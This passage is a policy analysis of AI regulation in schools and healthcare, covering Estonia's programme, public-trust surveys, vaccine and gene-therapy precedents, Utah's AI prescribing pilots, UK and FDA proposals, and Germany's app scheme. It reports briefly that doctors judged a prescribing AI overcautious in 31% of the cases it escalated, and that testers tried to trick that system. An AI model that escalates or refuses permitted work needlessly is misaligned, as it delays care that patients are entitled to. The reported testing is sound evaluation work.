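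Early findings concern attitudes and access. AI Leap and two youth organisations held discussions with 950 pupils in 18 schools. The pupils most often stressed that AI can't replace teachers and classmates, and they also wanted clear agreements about its use (Õpetajate Leht, *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid*, 2026). A participant in the programme who interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers found a wide gap between schools, with people in some not knowing how to create an account or change a password (Õpetajate Leht, *Tehisaru*, 2026). Thirty-three interviews are too few to show how common this is. In those schools, though, a lack of basic help was holding back use, and lifting a safety rule wouldn't have fixed that.

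The programme's foundation also commissioned an independent analysis from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, covering 12 risks, including unreliable assessment, a weaker role for teachers and harm to the Estonian language. It concludes that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational aims guide the technology (Õpetajate Leht, *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses*, 2026). AI Leap presents the analysis as a way to find problems while the programme is still developing. The newspaper reported the results a year after the launch, so Estonia has been making corrections as the programme runs instead of finishing its checks first.

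South Korea launched a national AI textbook programme in March 2025, but in August its parliament reduced the textbooks to optional teaching material after complaints about errors, privacy and extra work for teachers.

### How could anyone measure the learning lost to a ban?

Few studies measure how much a restriction affects pupils' learning. Trials of AI tutors don't measure this, because they compare pupils who receive a tool with pupils who don't. Some pupils use another chatbot at home when their school bans AI, and many would ignore the school's tool if there were no ban. Both behaviours reduce the ban's effect on average scores.

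Suppose a good tutor raises scores by 0.19 SD, the average in the trials that Contractor and Reyes combined. If a ban halves the share of pupils who use one, from all to half, average scores fall by about 0.10 SD. If it lowers the share by only a quarter of all pupils, they fall by about 0.05 SD. To detect such differences, researchers could randomly choose which schools lift the ban first, and test everyone without AI a year later. The number of schools they need is roughly:

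4 × (2.8 ÷ *d*)² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*) × *u*

Here *d* is the effect in SD, *r* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools, *n* is the number of pupils tested in each school, and *u* is the share of the variation that pupils' earlier scores don't predict. The 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold. With plausible values of 0.15 for *r*, 100 for *n* and 0.25 for *u*, detecting an effect of 0.10 SD requires about 125 schools, and detecting one of 0.05 SD requires about 500.

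The researchers would also have to record what pupils use at home, or they couldn't tell a harmless ban from one that pupils had evaded. They should report results separately for pupils without their own computer, because a ban could harm them most.

New York has enough schools for such a study, and a panel of parents, teachers, pupils and experts will report on the moratorium's effects. But the moratorium began in every school at once, so the city has no similar schools without it to use as a comparison. Officials could still create a comparison in autumn 2027 by letting a randomly chosen half of the schools use approved tools a year before the rest.

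## Does public trust in AI depend on safety rules?

Distrust can keep AI out of schools and hospitals even where no law forbids it. In New York, for example, a school district withdrew its draft AI policy after parents objected. Safety rules that reduce distrust might therefore increase use, as Carpenter and colleagues' theory of approval predicts. In experiments, people are more willing to use medical AI when they learn that a regulator has approved it or that a doctor checks its results. But hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots that no regulator has approved, and approval can also make people trust a poor product.

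### What reassures patients?

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) tested which facts about a medical AI device make people willing to use it. The researchers recruited 340 American adults from a register of volunteers for health research and showed them labels for an imaginary smartwatch app. The app checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Every label gave the same purpose and instructions, but eight other pieces of information varied.

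Each participant did two experiments. In one, they compared 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, picked the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. In the other, they saw four randomly assigned labels one at a time and rated how likely they were to use each device. The researchers varied the eight facts separately so they could estimate the effect of each with the others held constant.

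| Information on the label | Compared with | Increase in the chance of choosing the device for use | Odds of a higher rating for likely use (1 = no effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a regulator | No mention | 13.3 points | 1.73 |
| High accuracy | Low accuracy | 14.9 points | 1.59 |
| A doctor checks the results | No mention | 17.9 points | 1.47 |
| Endorsement by experts | No mention | 9.0 points | 1.17 |
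| Patients opt in to data sharing | Patients opt out | 10.9 points | 1.03 |
| Benefit over usual care | No mention | 15.6 points | 0.99 |
| External validation | Internal validation | 3.6 points | 0.97 |
| Proactive safety checks | Reactive safety checks | 0.7 points | 0.93 |

In the ratings, only the effects of approval, accuracy and a doctor's checks were too large to put down to chance. Hearing of an approval made the odds that people would use the device an estimated 1.73 times as high, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.31 to 2.30. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 66% of people would use the device without hearing of any approval, odds 1.73 times as high would mean that 77% would use it after hearing of one.

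Some labels in Zhu and colleagues' study mentioned approval and others didn't, but every label described some protection for safety and privacy. The small effects of varying those protections show that people didn't much mind whether the company looked for faults in advance or reacted to them. The study didn't test whether people would accept a device with no safety checks, so it doesn't show that patients care about approval but not about safety or privacy.

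The choices were also hypothetical. The researchers told participants to imagine that their own doctor had recommended the device, which may have reassured them before they read anything. In the paired comparisons, participants could not reject both devices. Almost all of them had health insurance, and 78% had at least a bachelor's degree. They also did not have to wait for approval, so the experiment measured the trust that approval creates but not the effect of the delay it can cause.

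Approval had less effect on some of the people who might most need reassurance. It raised the chance of choosing a device by 20 percentage points among people who found health information easy to read, but by only 6 points among those who found it harder. The effect was 19 points among people who had a check-up in the past year and 4 points among everyone else. A doctor's oversight had the largest effect among people aged 55 or over, raising the chance by 30 points.

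A much larger British survey supports the finding on oversight. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) asked 8,000 members of the public about six possible uses of AI in the health service. It told half of them that staff would check the AI's decisions, and the other half that no checks were planned. Support was markedly lower among those told there would be no checks, especially for diagnosis and treatment.

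### What people say about the rules

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare invited anyone interested to comment on the current rules and received 761 responses. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) reports that 77% of patients and members of the public called the rules too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. More healthcare professionals called the rules loose (52%) than restrictive (37%). Among the organisations that employ them, 48% called the rules restrictive and 38% called them loose.

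These respondents chose to take part, so the percentages don't represent the wider public or the whole industry. The two sides also disagree less than it appears from the figures. Most respondents in every group, including industry, thought current safety and performance standards were insufficient, and most said the same about the requirements for clinical evidence. A company can reasonably find the rules burdensome and still think they require the wrong tests. "Insufficient" might also mean unclear, in which case some of these companies wanted better guidance rather than stricter tests.

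Representative surveys also find a preference for caution. When the Health Foundation asked people to choose, 71% thought strict rules mattered more than encouraging companies to develop AI in the UK, and 72% thought having plenty of evidence that tools work mattered more than getting them quickly. Neither question mentioned patients who might suffer while they waited. When the choice was about health advice, 45% preferred getting it as fast as possible and 55% preferred always getting it from a person. People may care more about speed when they can picture needing it themselves.

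In a poll by King's Health Partners (2026), a group of London hospitals and a university, 76% of respondents wanted official approval for AI tools used in patient care even if this slowed their adoption. Only 17% thought doctors should be free to choose tools without that approval.

People given time to discuss the issue reached similar views. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that 78 participants in workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff saw large potential benefits but put accuracy and oversight ahead of faster adoption. The full report, *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), describes public support as conditional on strong safeguards. The Commission's final recommendations, announced in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), aim to combine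 such safeguards with faster access.

Approval may reassure people partly because they can't check a device themselves. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people in the UK, most from minority or marginalised groups, about the harm medical AI might do. Participants thought many organisations shared responsibility for preventing that harm, but looked mainly to regulators.

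### Why are clinicians more confident?

Among 2,027 health service staff in the Health Foundation survey, 80% supported using AI in patient care, compared with 54% of the public. 61% of staff agreed that it was safe, compared with 32% of the public. Half of the staff thought AI was more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness. The sample included administrators as well as clinicians, and the survey doesn't show whether the staff's confidence came from using AI or from hoping it would reduce their work.

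For *Use First, Trust Later?*, Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 65 managers and doctors, mostly radiologists, at four Israeli hospitals. Experience seems to have shaped the doctors' trust in AI. They used it to analyse scans and gradually learned when to rely on it. One filtered its warnings of brain bleeds at night because it raised too many false alarms. Many interviewees complained that there were no clear rules for using AI after its approval, though some also valued the freedom to experiment. Approval may have brought the software into the hospitals, but doctors still had to work out for themselves how far to trust it. The hospitals' managers identified the interviewees, so the study may have missed colleagues who had stopped using the software.

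Rules can also discourage the staff who have to follow them from using AI. Tănase, Zaharia and colleagues (2026) surveyed 109 clinicians, managers and other health workers for *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Literacy, Governance Readiness, and Adoption Intentions in Romanian Healthcare*. Each person took a 20-question test on AI law and answered questions about trust, the burden of compliance and plans to use AI. The table shows how the odds of a strong intention to use AI differed between otherwise similar people.

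| Difference between two people | Odds of a strong intention to use AI |
|---|---|
| Knows more about AI law | 1.85 times as high |
| Trusts AI more | 1.72 times as high |
| Expects a heavier compliance burden | 0.64 times as high |

Each difference is one standard deviation. The EU's AI Act could therefore encourage staff who understand it to use AI and discourage those who expect it to create a lot of work. Only 26% of those surveyed were familiar with the Act, so most could still be trained on it. But the survey took place only once, and people who already wanted to use AI may have had more reason to study the law.

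### Cautious answers and everyday use

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. In the poll by King's Health Partners, one in seven people had turned to an AI chatbot instead of contacting a family doctor or another part of the health service. People most often gave convenience and curiosity as their reasons for asking chatbots about health.

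These answers don't prove that people ignore their own principles. About a quarter of the public didn't choose compulsory approval in the same poll, so everyone who had replaced a doctor with a chatbot could in theory belong to that group. The two questions also concern different situations. Someone who consults a chatbot at home decides when to use it and can ignore the answer, while a patient whose hospital uses AI may have no choice and may not know about it. A person can therefore consistently want strict rules for the hospital's software and none for a chatbot.

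Use is also a poor measure of trust. People who can't get an appointment may ask a chatbot they don't much believe. Some people don't want AI advice even from a health service. In England, 49% of people surveyed by the Health Foundation said they would be happy to get AI advice on non-urgent problems through the official NHS app, and 32% said they would not.

The popularity of chatbots is therefore weak evidence about whether people trust AI that a hospital or school chooses for them. Patients and parents can object to that choice, and the institution has to answer to them.

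Online discussions also show what people worry about without a researcher's prompting. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, analysed 6,514 posts from medical forums on Reddit. About 32% were mainly about human oversight and 30% about clinical safety, while fewer than 2% were about personally identifying information. People who mentioned FDA approval tended to treat it as a sign, but not a guarantee, that a product was trustworthy. Posts about data privacy jumped after a ChatGPT data leak and after a breach at a file-transfer service, then fell back within weeks. People may have taken longer to trust the companies again than to stop posting about the incidents.

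### Can one disaster set back a whole technology?

Supporters of strict rules often argue that a single scandal could turn the public against AI for years. Gene therapy, which treats disease by changing or adding genes, is a common example. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a virus carrying a corrected gene. He had a mild form of a rare liver disorder, which he controlled with diet and drugs, and the trial was meant to test safety, not to cure him.

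The trial already had safety rules, and investigators found that the researchers had broken some of them. They had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and the consent form left out the deaths of monkeys in related experiments. The FDA stopped the institute's human trials in January 2000. When the US National Institutes of Health asked other researchers using the same type of virus for missing reports, it learned of 691 serious adverse events. The researchers had reported only 39 of these on time.

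Europe did not approve a gene therapy until 2012, and the United States approved its first for an inherited disease in 2017. But Gelsinger's death can't explain the whole delay. In 2002 French doctors found leukaemia in children whose immune systems had been repaired by gene therapy, because the inserted gene had switched on a cancer gene. Researchers needed safer ways to deliver genes, and they kept working on them. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania institute, turned to a different type of virus. His laboratory discovered the variant used in Zolgensma, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease that often kills babies, which the FDA approved in 2019. The field probably lost money and time because of the disaster, but the disaster also pushed researchers away from a dangerous method.

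The Philippines offers a clearer example of lost public trust. In 2016 the government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine, and more than 800,000 had received it by late 2017. Sanofi, the manufacturer, then announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. The government stopped the programme, and public officials blamed the vaccine for children's deaths before anyone had established the cause.

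Heidi Larson, Kenneth Hartigan-Go and Alexandre de Figueiredo compared national surveys from 2015 and 2018. The share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were safe fell from 82% to 21%, and the share who strongly agreed that they were important fell from 93% to 32%. These falls include people who moved to milder agreement, so they overstate how many came to reject vaccines. The change is still very large, and it concerned vaccines in general, not just Dengvaxia. A measles outbreak killed hundreds of people in 2019, although measles vaccination had been falling before the scare.

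Dengvaxia probably prevented more illness than it caused. Advisers to the World Health Organization later estimated that, where 70% of people had already had dengue, the vaccine would prevent about seven hospital admissions for each one it caused. This average did little to reassure parents whose child had never had dengue and now faced a higher risk. Testing children's blood before vaccination would have identified most of the children at higher risk, but would also have made the programme slower and more expensive.

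Distrust doesn't always spread so far. Air travel kept growing in 2019 while the 737 MAX was grounded. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference, because passengers had decades of experience with other aircraft and most parents in the Philippines had similar experience with other vaccines. How politicians and officials respond may matter as much as the original failure.

### Did vaccine pauses raise or lower confidence?

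A regulator that reacts quickly to a possible danger might show people that monitoring works, or it might frighten them. In March 2021 several European countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine against COVID-19 after reports of rare blood clots. YouGov polls found that the share of people who thought it safe fell from 54% to 36% in Italy and from 59% to 38% in Spain between February and late March. Confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines hardly changed. In Britain, which didn't pause the vaccine, about three quarters of people still thought it safe. But many Britons had already received it, and the polls can't separate the effect of the pauses from the effect of the news about clots.

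The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days in April 2021, after six cases of a rare clotting disorder in nearly 7 million doses. In a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, 46% of adults were then confident that this vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for Pfizer's and for Moderna's. The poll also found that 64% had been vaccinated or wanted a vaccine as soon as possible, about the same as the 61% a month earlier. Daily vaccinations began to fall around the time of the pause, but most of the adults who were keenest to be vaccinated had already had a dose by then.

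Denmark went further and dropped the AstraZeneca vaccine in April. By September, more than 80% of Danes over the age of 12 were fully vaccinated. Danes have unusually high trust in their health authorities, and they had other vaccines to choose from, so a country without these advantages might have fared worse.

These pauses lowered confidence in the vaccine concerned, and there is little sign that they raised confidence in vaccination as a whole. But an experiment suggests that openness has a longer-term benefit. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) showed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a fictional vaccine. Being open about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but helped sustain their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered their trust without making them more willing to take it.

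A hospital that suspends a faulty AI tool should therefore expect patients to lose confidence in that tool. If patients trust the hospital and can still get good care, the suspension won't necessarily reduce their confidence in other AI tools. Hiding the fault might preserve confidence for a while, but the university that ran Gelsinger's trial lost far more when investigators discovered what its researchers had left out.

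### When approval makes people trust a poor product

Trust helps patients only if the product works well. In paired comparisons by Zhu and colleagues, approval raised the chance that people would trust a device by 19 percentage points, while changing its accuracy from low to high raised it by 17. An approved but less accurate device could therefore get about as much trust as a more accurate one without approval. When people rated single labels, they were also less inclined to seek a second opinion if they read that the device was approved. Skipping the second opinion saves time if the device is accurate, but an inaccurate one might miss an irregular heartbeat that a doctor would have found.

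The participants responded to a bare statement of approval without knowing what the regulator had checked. In Carpenter and colleagues' theory, the evidence behind the approval is what matters. A weak approval process might reassure patients just as much as a demanding one until something goes wrong. This is a real danger with 510(k) clearance. The Philippine regulator had also approved Dengvaxia before the school programme began.

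A survey that measures only whether a rule increases trust can't show whether the rule helps people choose good products. To test that, researchers could show people good and poor products, with and without an approval, and measure whether the approval leads them to choose the good ones more often. They would need to use the regulator's real decisions, because an approval can't help people choose if good and poor products receive it equally often.

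Publishing test results would help some patients judge a device for themselves. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, high accuracy made people with high health literacy 21 points more likely to choose a device, compared with only 8 points for those with low health literacy. Many patients will therefore depend on a regulator or doctor to interpret the results. The University of Cambridge (2026) group that welcomed the Commission's report doubts that publicity campaigns can create confidence in AI, and expects confidence to grow when people encounter systems that improve their care.

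## Can AI be let into use early without giving up safety checks?

Staged authorisation lets people use a product under close supervision, which loosens as evidence of its safety builds up. Utah is trying it with AI that prescribes medicines, and a British commission has proposed it for new medical AI. Some patients get the tool sooner than they would after a long trial, and their treatment produces evidence about it. But the closely supervised stages usually include too few patients to reveal rare harms, so safety depends on monitoring that continues long afterwards.

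### How Utah's pilots work

Since 2024, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to suspend specific state rules so that a company can test an AI product. The company submits a safety plan, and the office consults medical specialists about health products. The company and the office then sign an agreement that limits what the AI may do and for how long. Four companies (Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August) had pilots by October 2026, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

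Doctronic's AI system, launched in Utah in January 2026, renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and contraceptives but no injections. Controlled substances are also excluded. Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), patients prove their identity and photograph the label or pill bottle. The AI checks the details against a prescription network and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the drug still works. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review.

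Nolla Health's pilot, announced in October, goes further because its AI issues new prescriptions. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical acne treatments and that the service starts at $4.99 a month. Both pilots reduce the doctor's role in steps.

| | Doctor approves each prescription before it is issued | Doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Doctor reviews a sample |
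|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Nolla, acne | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly |

The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before each step, so treating enough patients isn't supposed to be sufficient. The benchmarks in Doctronic's agreement include how often doctors agree with the AI and how often patients ask for a doctor, but they have no minimum scores. This lets officials use their judgement, but outsiders can't tell in advance what would count as failure. Fierce Healthcare also describes the middle stage differently, with doctors checking 10% of cases. If that is now the plan, they would review about 100 of the 1,000 patients instead of all of them.

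Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law also technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it won't intervene. If federal regulators change their position, they could end the pilots regardless of the results.

### What has the renewal pilot found?

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed those cases, and in 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate.

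The 97% figure is less impressive than it seems because the second doctor saw only cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fairer check would also send a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had accepted. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for Utah's medical board by the State of Utah, gives a more useful comparison, reporting that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. But the sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a symptom it hadn't asked about. The state has since begun an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list.

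Doctors thought the AI was overcautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, or about 9% of all cases. This is much less harmful than a chatbot refusing unnecessarily, because the patient still gets an answer from a doctor.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to trick the system. It also reports that the state had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most of those measures for later stages. Seven months after the launch, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so the pilot has probably saved doctors little time so far. A staged rollout can also delay benefits, although patients may already gain from a service that is open all night and works in several languages.

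In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which had started without their advice. They warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without a proper assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Such patients might never appear in an incident report, because nothing sudden happens to them. State officials refused to suspend the pilot while doctors were approving every renewal, but later formed a working group with the board.

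### What can 500 patients reveal?

Suppose an AI prescriber seriously harms a share *h* of its patients. The chance that none of *n* patients is seriously harmed is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. If none is, the highest rate of serious harm still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the value of *h* that makes this chance 5%, roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Patients, none harmed | Highest plausible rate of harm | Chance of seeing at least one case if the true rate is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
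|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 92% | 22% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Almost certain | 71% | 12% |

Nolla's first 500 patients should therefore be enough to reveal a system that often goes badly wrong, but probably not a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. Even after 1,250 patients without harm, the true rate could still be 2,400 injuries per million patients. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients. Starting with 500 may be reasonable for mild acne creams, since few serious injuries are likely, but a drug that can cause fatal bleeding would need far more.

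Small samples also contain few unusual patients. For example, some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy. If one patient in 200 were pregnant, the first 500 would include only two or three pregnant patients, too few to show whether the AI reliably asks about pregnancy.

When doctors check only a 10% sample of prescriptions, nine out of ten dangerous ones pass without review, and a repeated error affects ten patients on average before a reviewer sees it. With a 5% sample, it affects 20. Sampling can show that a system has become worse overall, but it protects individual patients poorly. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, similarly objects that human review in these pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous.

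Conventional trials can also miss rare harms. The Kenyan trial of an AI second opinion enrolled nearly 10,000 patients and was still too small to measure them. Staged authorisation could do better if the state kept following every patient through pharmacy and hospital records, because the number of patients would keep growing. Reviewing a sample of the AI's decisions can't replace this follow-up, since an allergic reaction or a stroke may not show up in the original consultation.

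### Britain's plan for "L-plates"

On 10 September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended that the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, let hospitals and clinics use new AI models under close supervision and tight limits until the models qualify for fuller authorisation. The arrangement is similar to the one for learner drivers in Britain, who must display an L-plate and have a qualified driver beside them.

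The Commission also wants monitoring throughout a product's working life, and a public service where patients can look up safety problems with a particular device. It recommends stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*). These proposals fit the British public's preference for oversight, but they aren't yet law. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) says a cross-government response will follow.

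The MHRA already runs a smaller scheme, the AI Airlock, which opened in 2024. Developers, regulators and health service staff test a few products together, in simulations, on stored data or in real clinics. The first group included Philips software that drafts part of a radiologist's report and a system from Newton's Tree that monitors other AI tools. Taking part doesn't mean a product is approved. The Airlock helps the regulator learn what evidence to ask for, whereas L-plates would let patients benefit while developers gathered that evidence.

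Both schemes need skilled staff. In response to the Commission, Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, questioned whether the health service has the capacity to monitor AI at the scale now needed. Utah faces the same problem on a smaller scale, with about 40 new pilot proposals to assess.

### The FDA's two questions about risk

In August 2026 the FDA suggested judging the risk of generative AI devices on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, from giving general information, to directing someone to take an action, to acting by itself. The other measures how serious the consequences of an error would be. A program that explains cholesterol would score low on both, and one that changes insulin doses without a person's approval would score high on both. In its final stage, Nolla's acne service would act fairly independently, but most of its errors would do little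 harm.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA didn't say which generative AI tools count as medical devices, how the two scales relate to the three existing risk classes, or how much evidence each level of risk would require. Firms may wait a long time for answers, since the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance took years to follow.

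The FDA is also considering testing AI for competence, much as examiners test doctors, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). People can ask generative AI so many different questions that testing a representative sample may be impractical. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) criticises Utah's approach and wants a licensing framework for AI that does a clinician's work. Utah officials are considering a "digital residency", in which the state would supervise an AI system as hospitals supervise newly qualified doctors.

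The comparison with doctors has limits. A fault in one model can harm patients in every clinic that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. A software update can also change a model after it has passed an exam. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposes broad claims of "competency" for another reason: they suggest human-like ability. It wants separate tests for each task, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care.

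The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, and the commenters also disagree about who should be responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The same problem has come up in Utah, where Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found Doctronic's contract unclear about the company's accountability if an AI error injured a patient. Nolla's contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), is stricter and bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim legal liability for physical harm the AI causes.

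The Chamber supports using the two scales to decide how much evidence a product needs, but not to create a new classification indirectly. It also wants the FDA to count the harm of sending people to hospital unnecessarily, as well as the harm of failing to send those who need to go.

The dispute over monitoring may be the most important, since the FDA might accept monitoring after sale in exchange for lighter checks before it. In response to an earlier FDA request, AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed universal monitoring requirements, arguing that existing quality rules were enough (MedTech Dive). FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* adds that the FDA's ideas for controls after sale may need new legal powers, while its ideas for premarket review appear to fit existing processes. The agency could therefore relax its checks before sale without being able to enforce the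 monitoring meant to replace them. Grennan and Town's stent study suggests that good monitoring would be very valuable, but it found no sign that such monitoring was happening.

### Approving updates in advance

Evidence from 500 patients applies to the version of the AI used to treat them. The predetermined change control plans that the FDA suggested for radiology software let a developer make agreed changes without a new application. A plan might let a developer retrain a program on images from new hospitals as long as the program's accuracy doesn't fall. The FDA began accepting such plans in 2020, before Congress explicitly authorized it to.

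This works less well when a medical product depends on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may change at any time. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect such changes. It also suggested that model developers voluntarily file technical information that device makers could cite in their own applications. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after officials have accepted it, and the changed tool gets less scrutiny than the original did. One safeguard would be to return a product to full review for its next few hundred patients whenever its underlying model changes.

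### Germany pays before the proof is complete

Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe health apps that public insurers must pay for. An app that meets basic safety and privacy standards but hasn't yet proved its benefit can join the list of covered apps provisionally for a year, which the regulator can extend by up to another year. The maker has to run a study during that time, or the app loses its place.

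By the end of 2024, 68 apps had joined the list, according to the national association of public insurers. Only 12 had proved their benefit when they joined, and nine of the 68 had since left, some because their studies failed to show a benefit. Insurers had spent about €234 million on the apps by then. Makers set their own price for the first year, and the prices negotiated afterwards have averaged less than half as much. The association represents the insurers who pay for the apps, so it has a reason to stress the waste.

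German patients got most of these apps earlier than they would have if proof had come first, and the payments gave small firms income during their trials. Early payment could also help in the United States, where much diagnostic AI seems to be held back because clearance doesn't guarantee payment. But Germany relaxed the proof of benefit and kept the basic safety requirements. Most of the apps offer structured programmes for problems such as insomnia or back pain, so a useless one mainly wastes money and time. Germany's experience is therefore little evidence of what would happen with AI that could injure people.

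### Models that hospitals build themselves

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres build for their own use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he would neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, and that three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

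A teaching hospital can compare its model's advice with what later happened to its patients, which a distant manufacturer often can't do. It also has no need to sell the model. But the people judging the model may be colleagues of those who built it, so outside auditors should have access to the results. A model that works in one teaching hospital might fail in a rural clinic with different patients, so lighter rules shouldn't automatically apply there.

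### When the later checks fail

The FDA has long let some drugs for serious conditions onto the market on preliminary evidence if the maker promises a further trial, a process called accelerated approval. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found 104 such approvals with unfinished trials. In 35 of them, at least one trial was past its planned completion date. Congress then allowed the FDA to require that the trial be under way before approval. A regulator could similarly require an AI company to have a working monitoring system before the first patient uses its product.

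Human checkers can also miss AI errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to about 45% among very experienced ones. Doctors who approve hundreds of sensible AI prescriptions may come to trust the AI just as much. If Nolla's reviewers noticed only half of the harmful errors and found none in 500 cases, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% instead of 0.6%.

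Airport security services test their staff by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. Utah could do the same by adding deliberately wrong prescriptions to the doctors' queue and cancelling them before they reach a pharmacy. The share of errors the doctors catch would show how far to trust their approval of the other prescriptions.

Regulators may not be able to remove a product quickly, even with clear evidence against it. The FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until April 2023 because its maker contested the withdrawal. Utah's agreements avoid this problem because they last 12 months unless the state extends them, and the state can end Doctronic's at any time for any reason. A provisional German listing also lapses without new evidence. When permission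 expires by default, the company has to justify continuing, instead of the regulator having to justify withdrawal as the FDA did with Makena.

An expiry date on a pilot is useful only if patients have another service to use when it ends. Doctronic notes in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. If clinics there relied on the AI instead of renewing prescriptions themselves, officials might hesitate to switch the AI off even after finding a fault. Keeping the ordinary service open during a pilot costs money, but it lets researchers compare that service with the AI.
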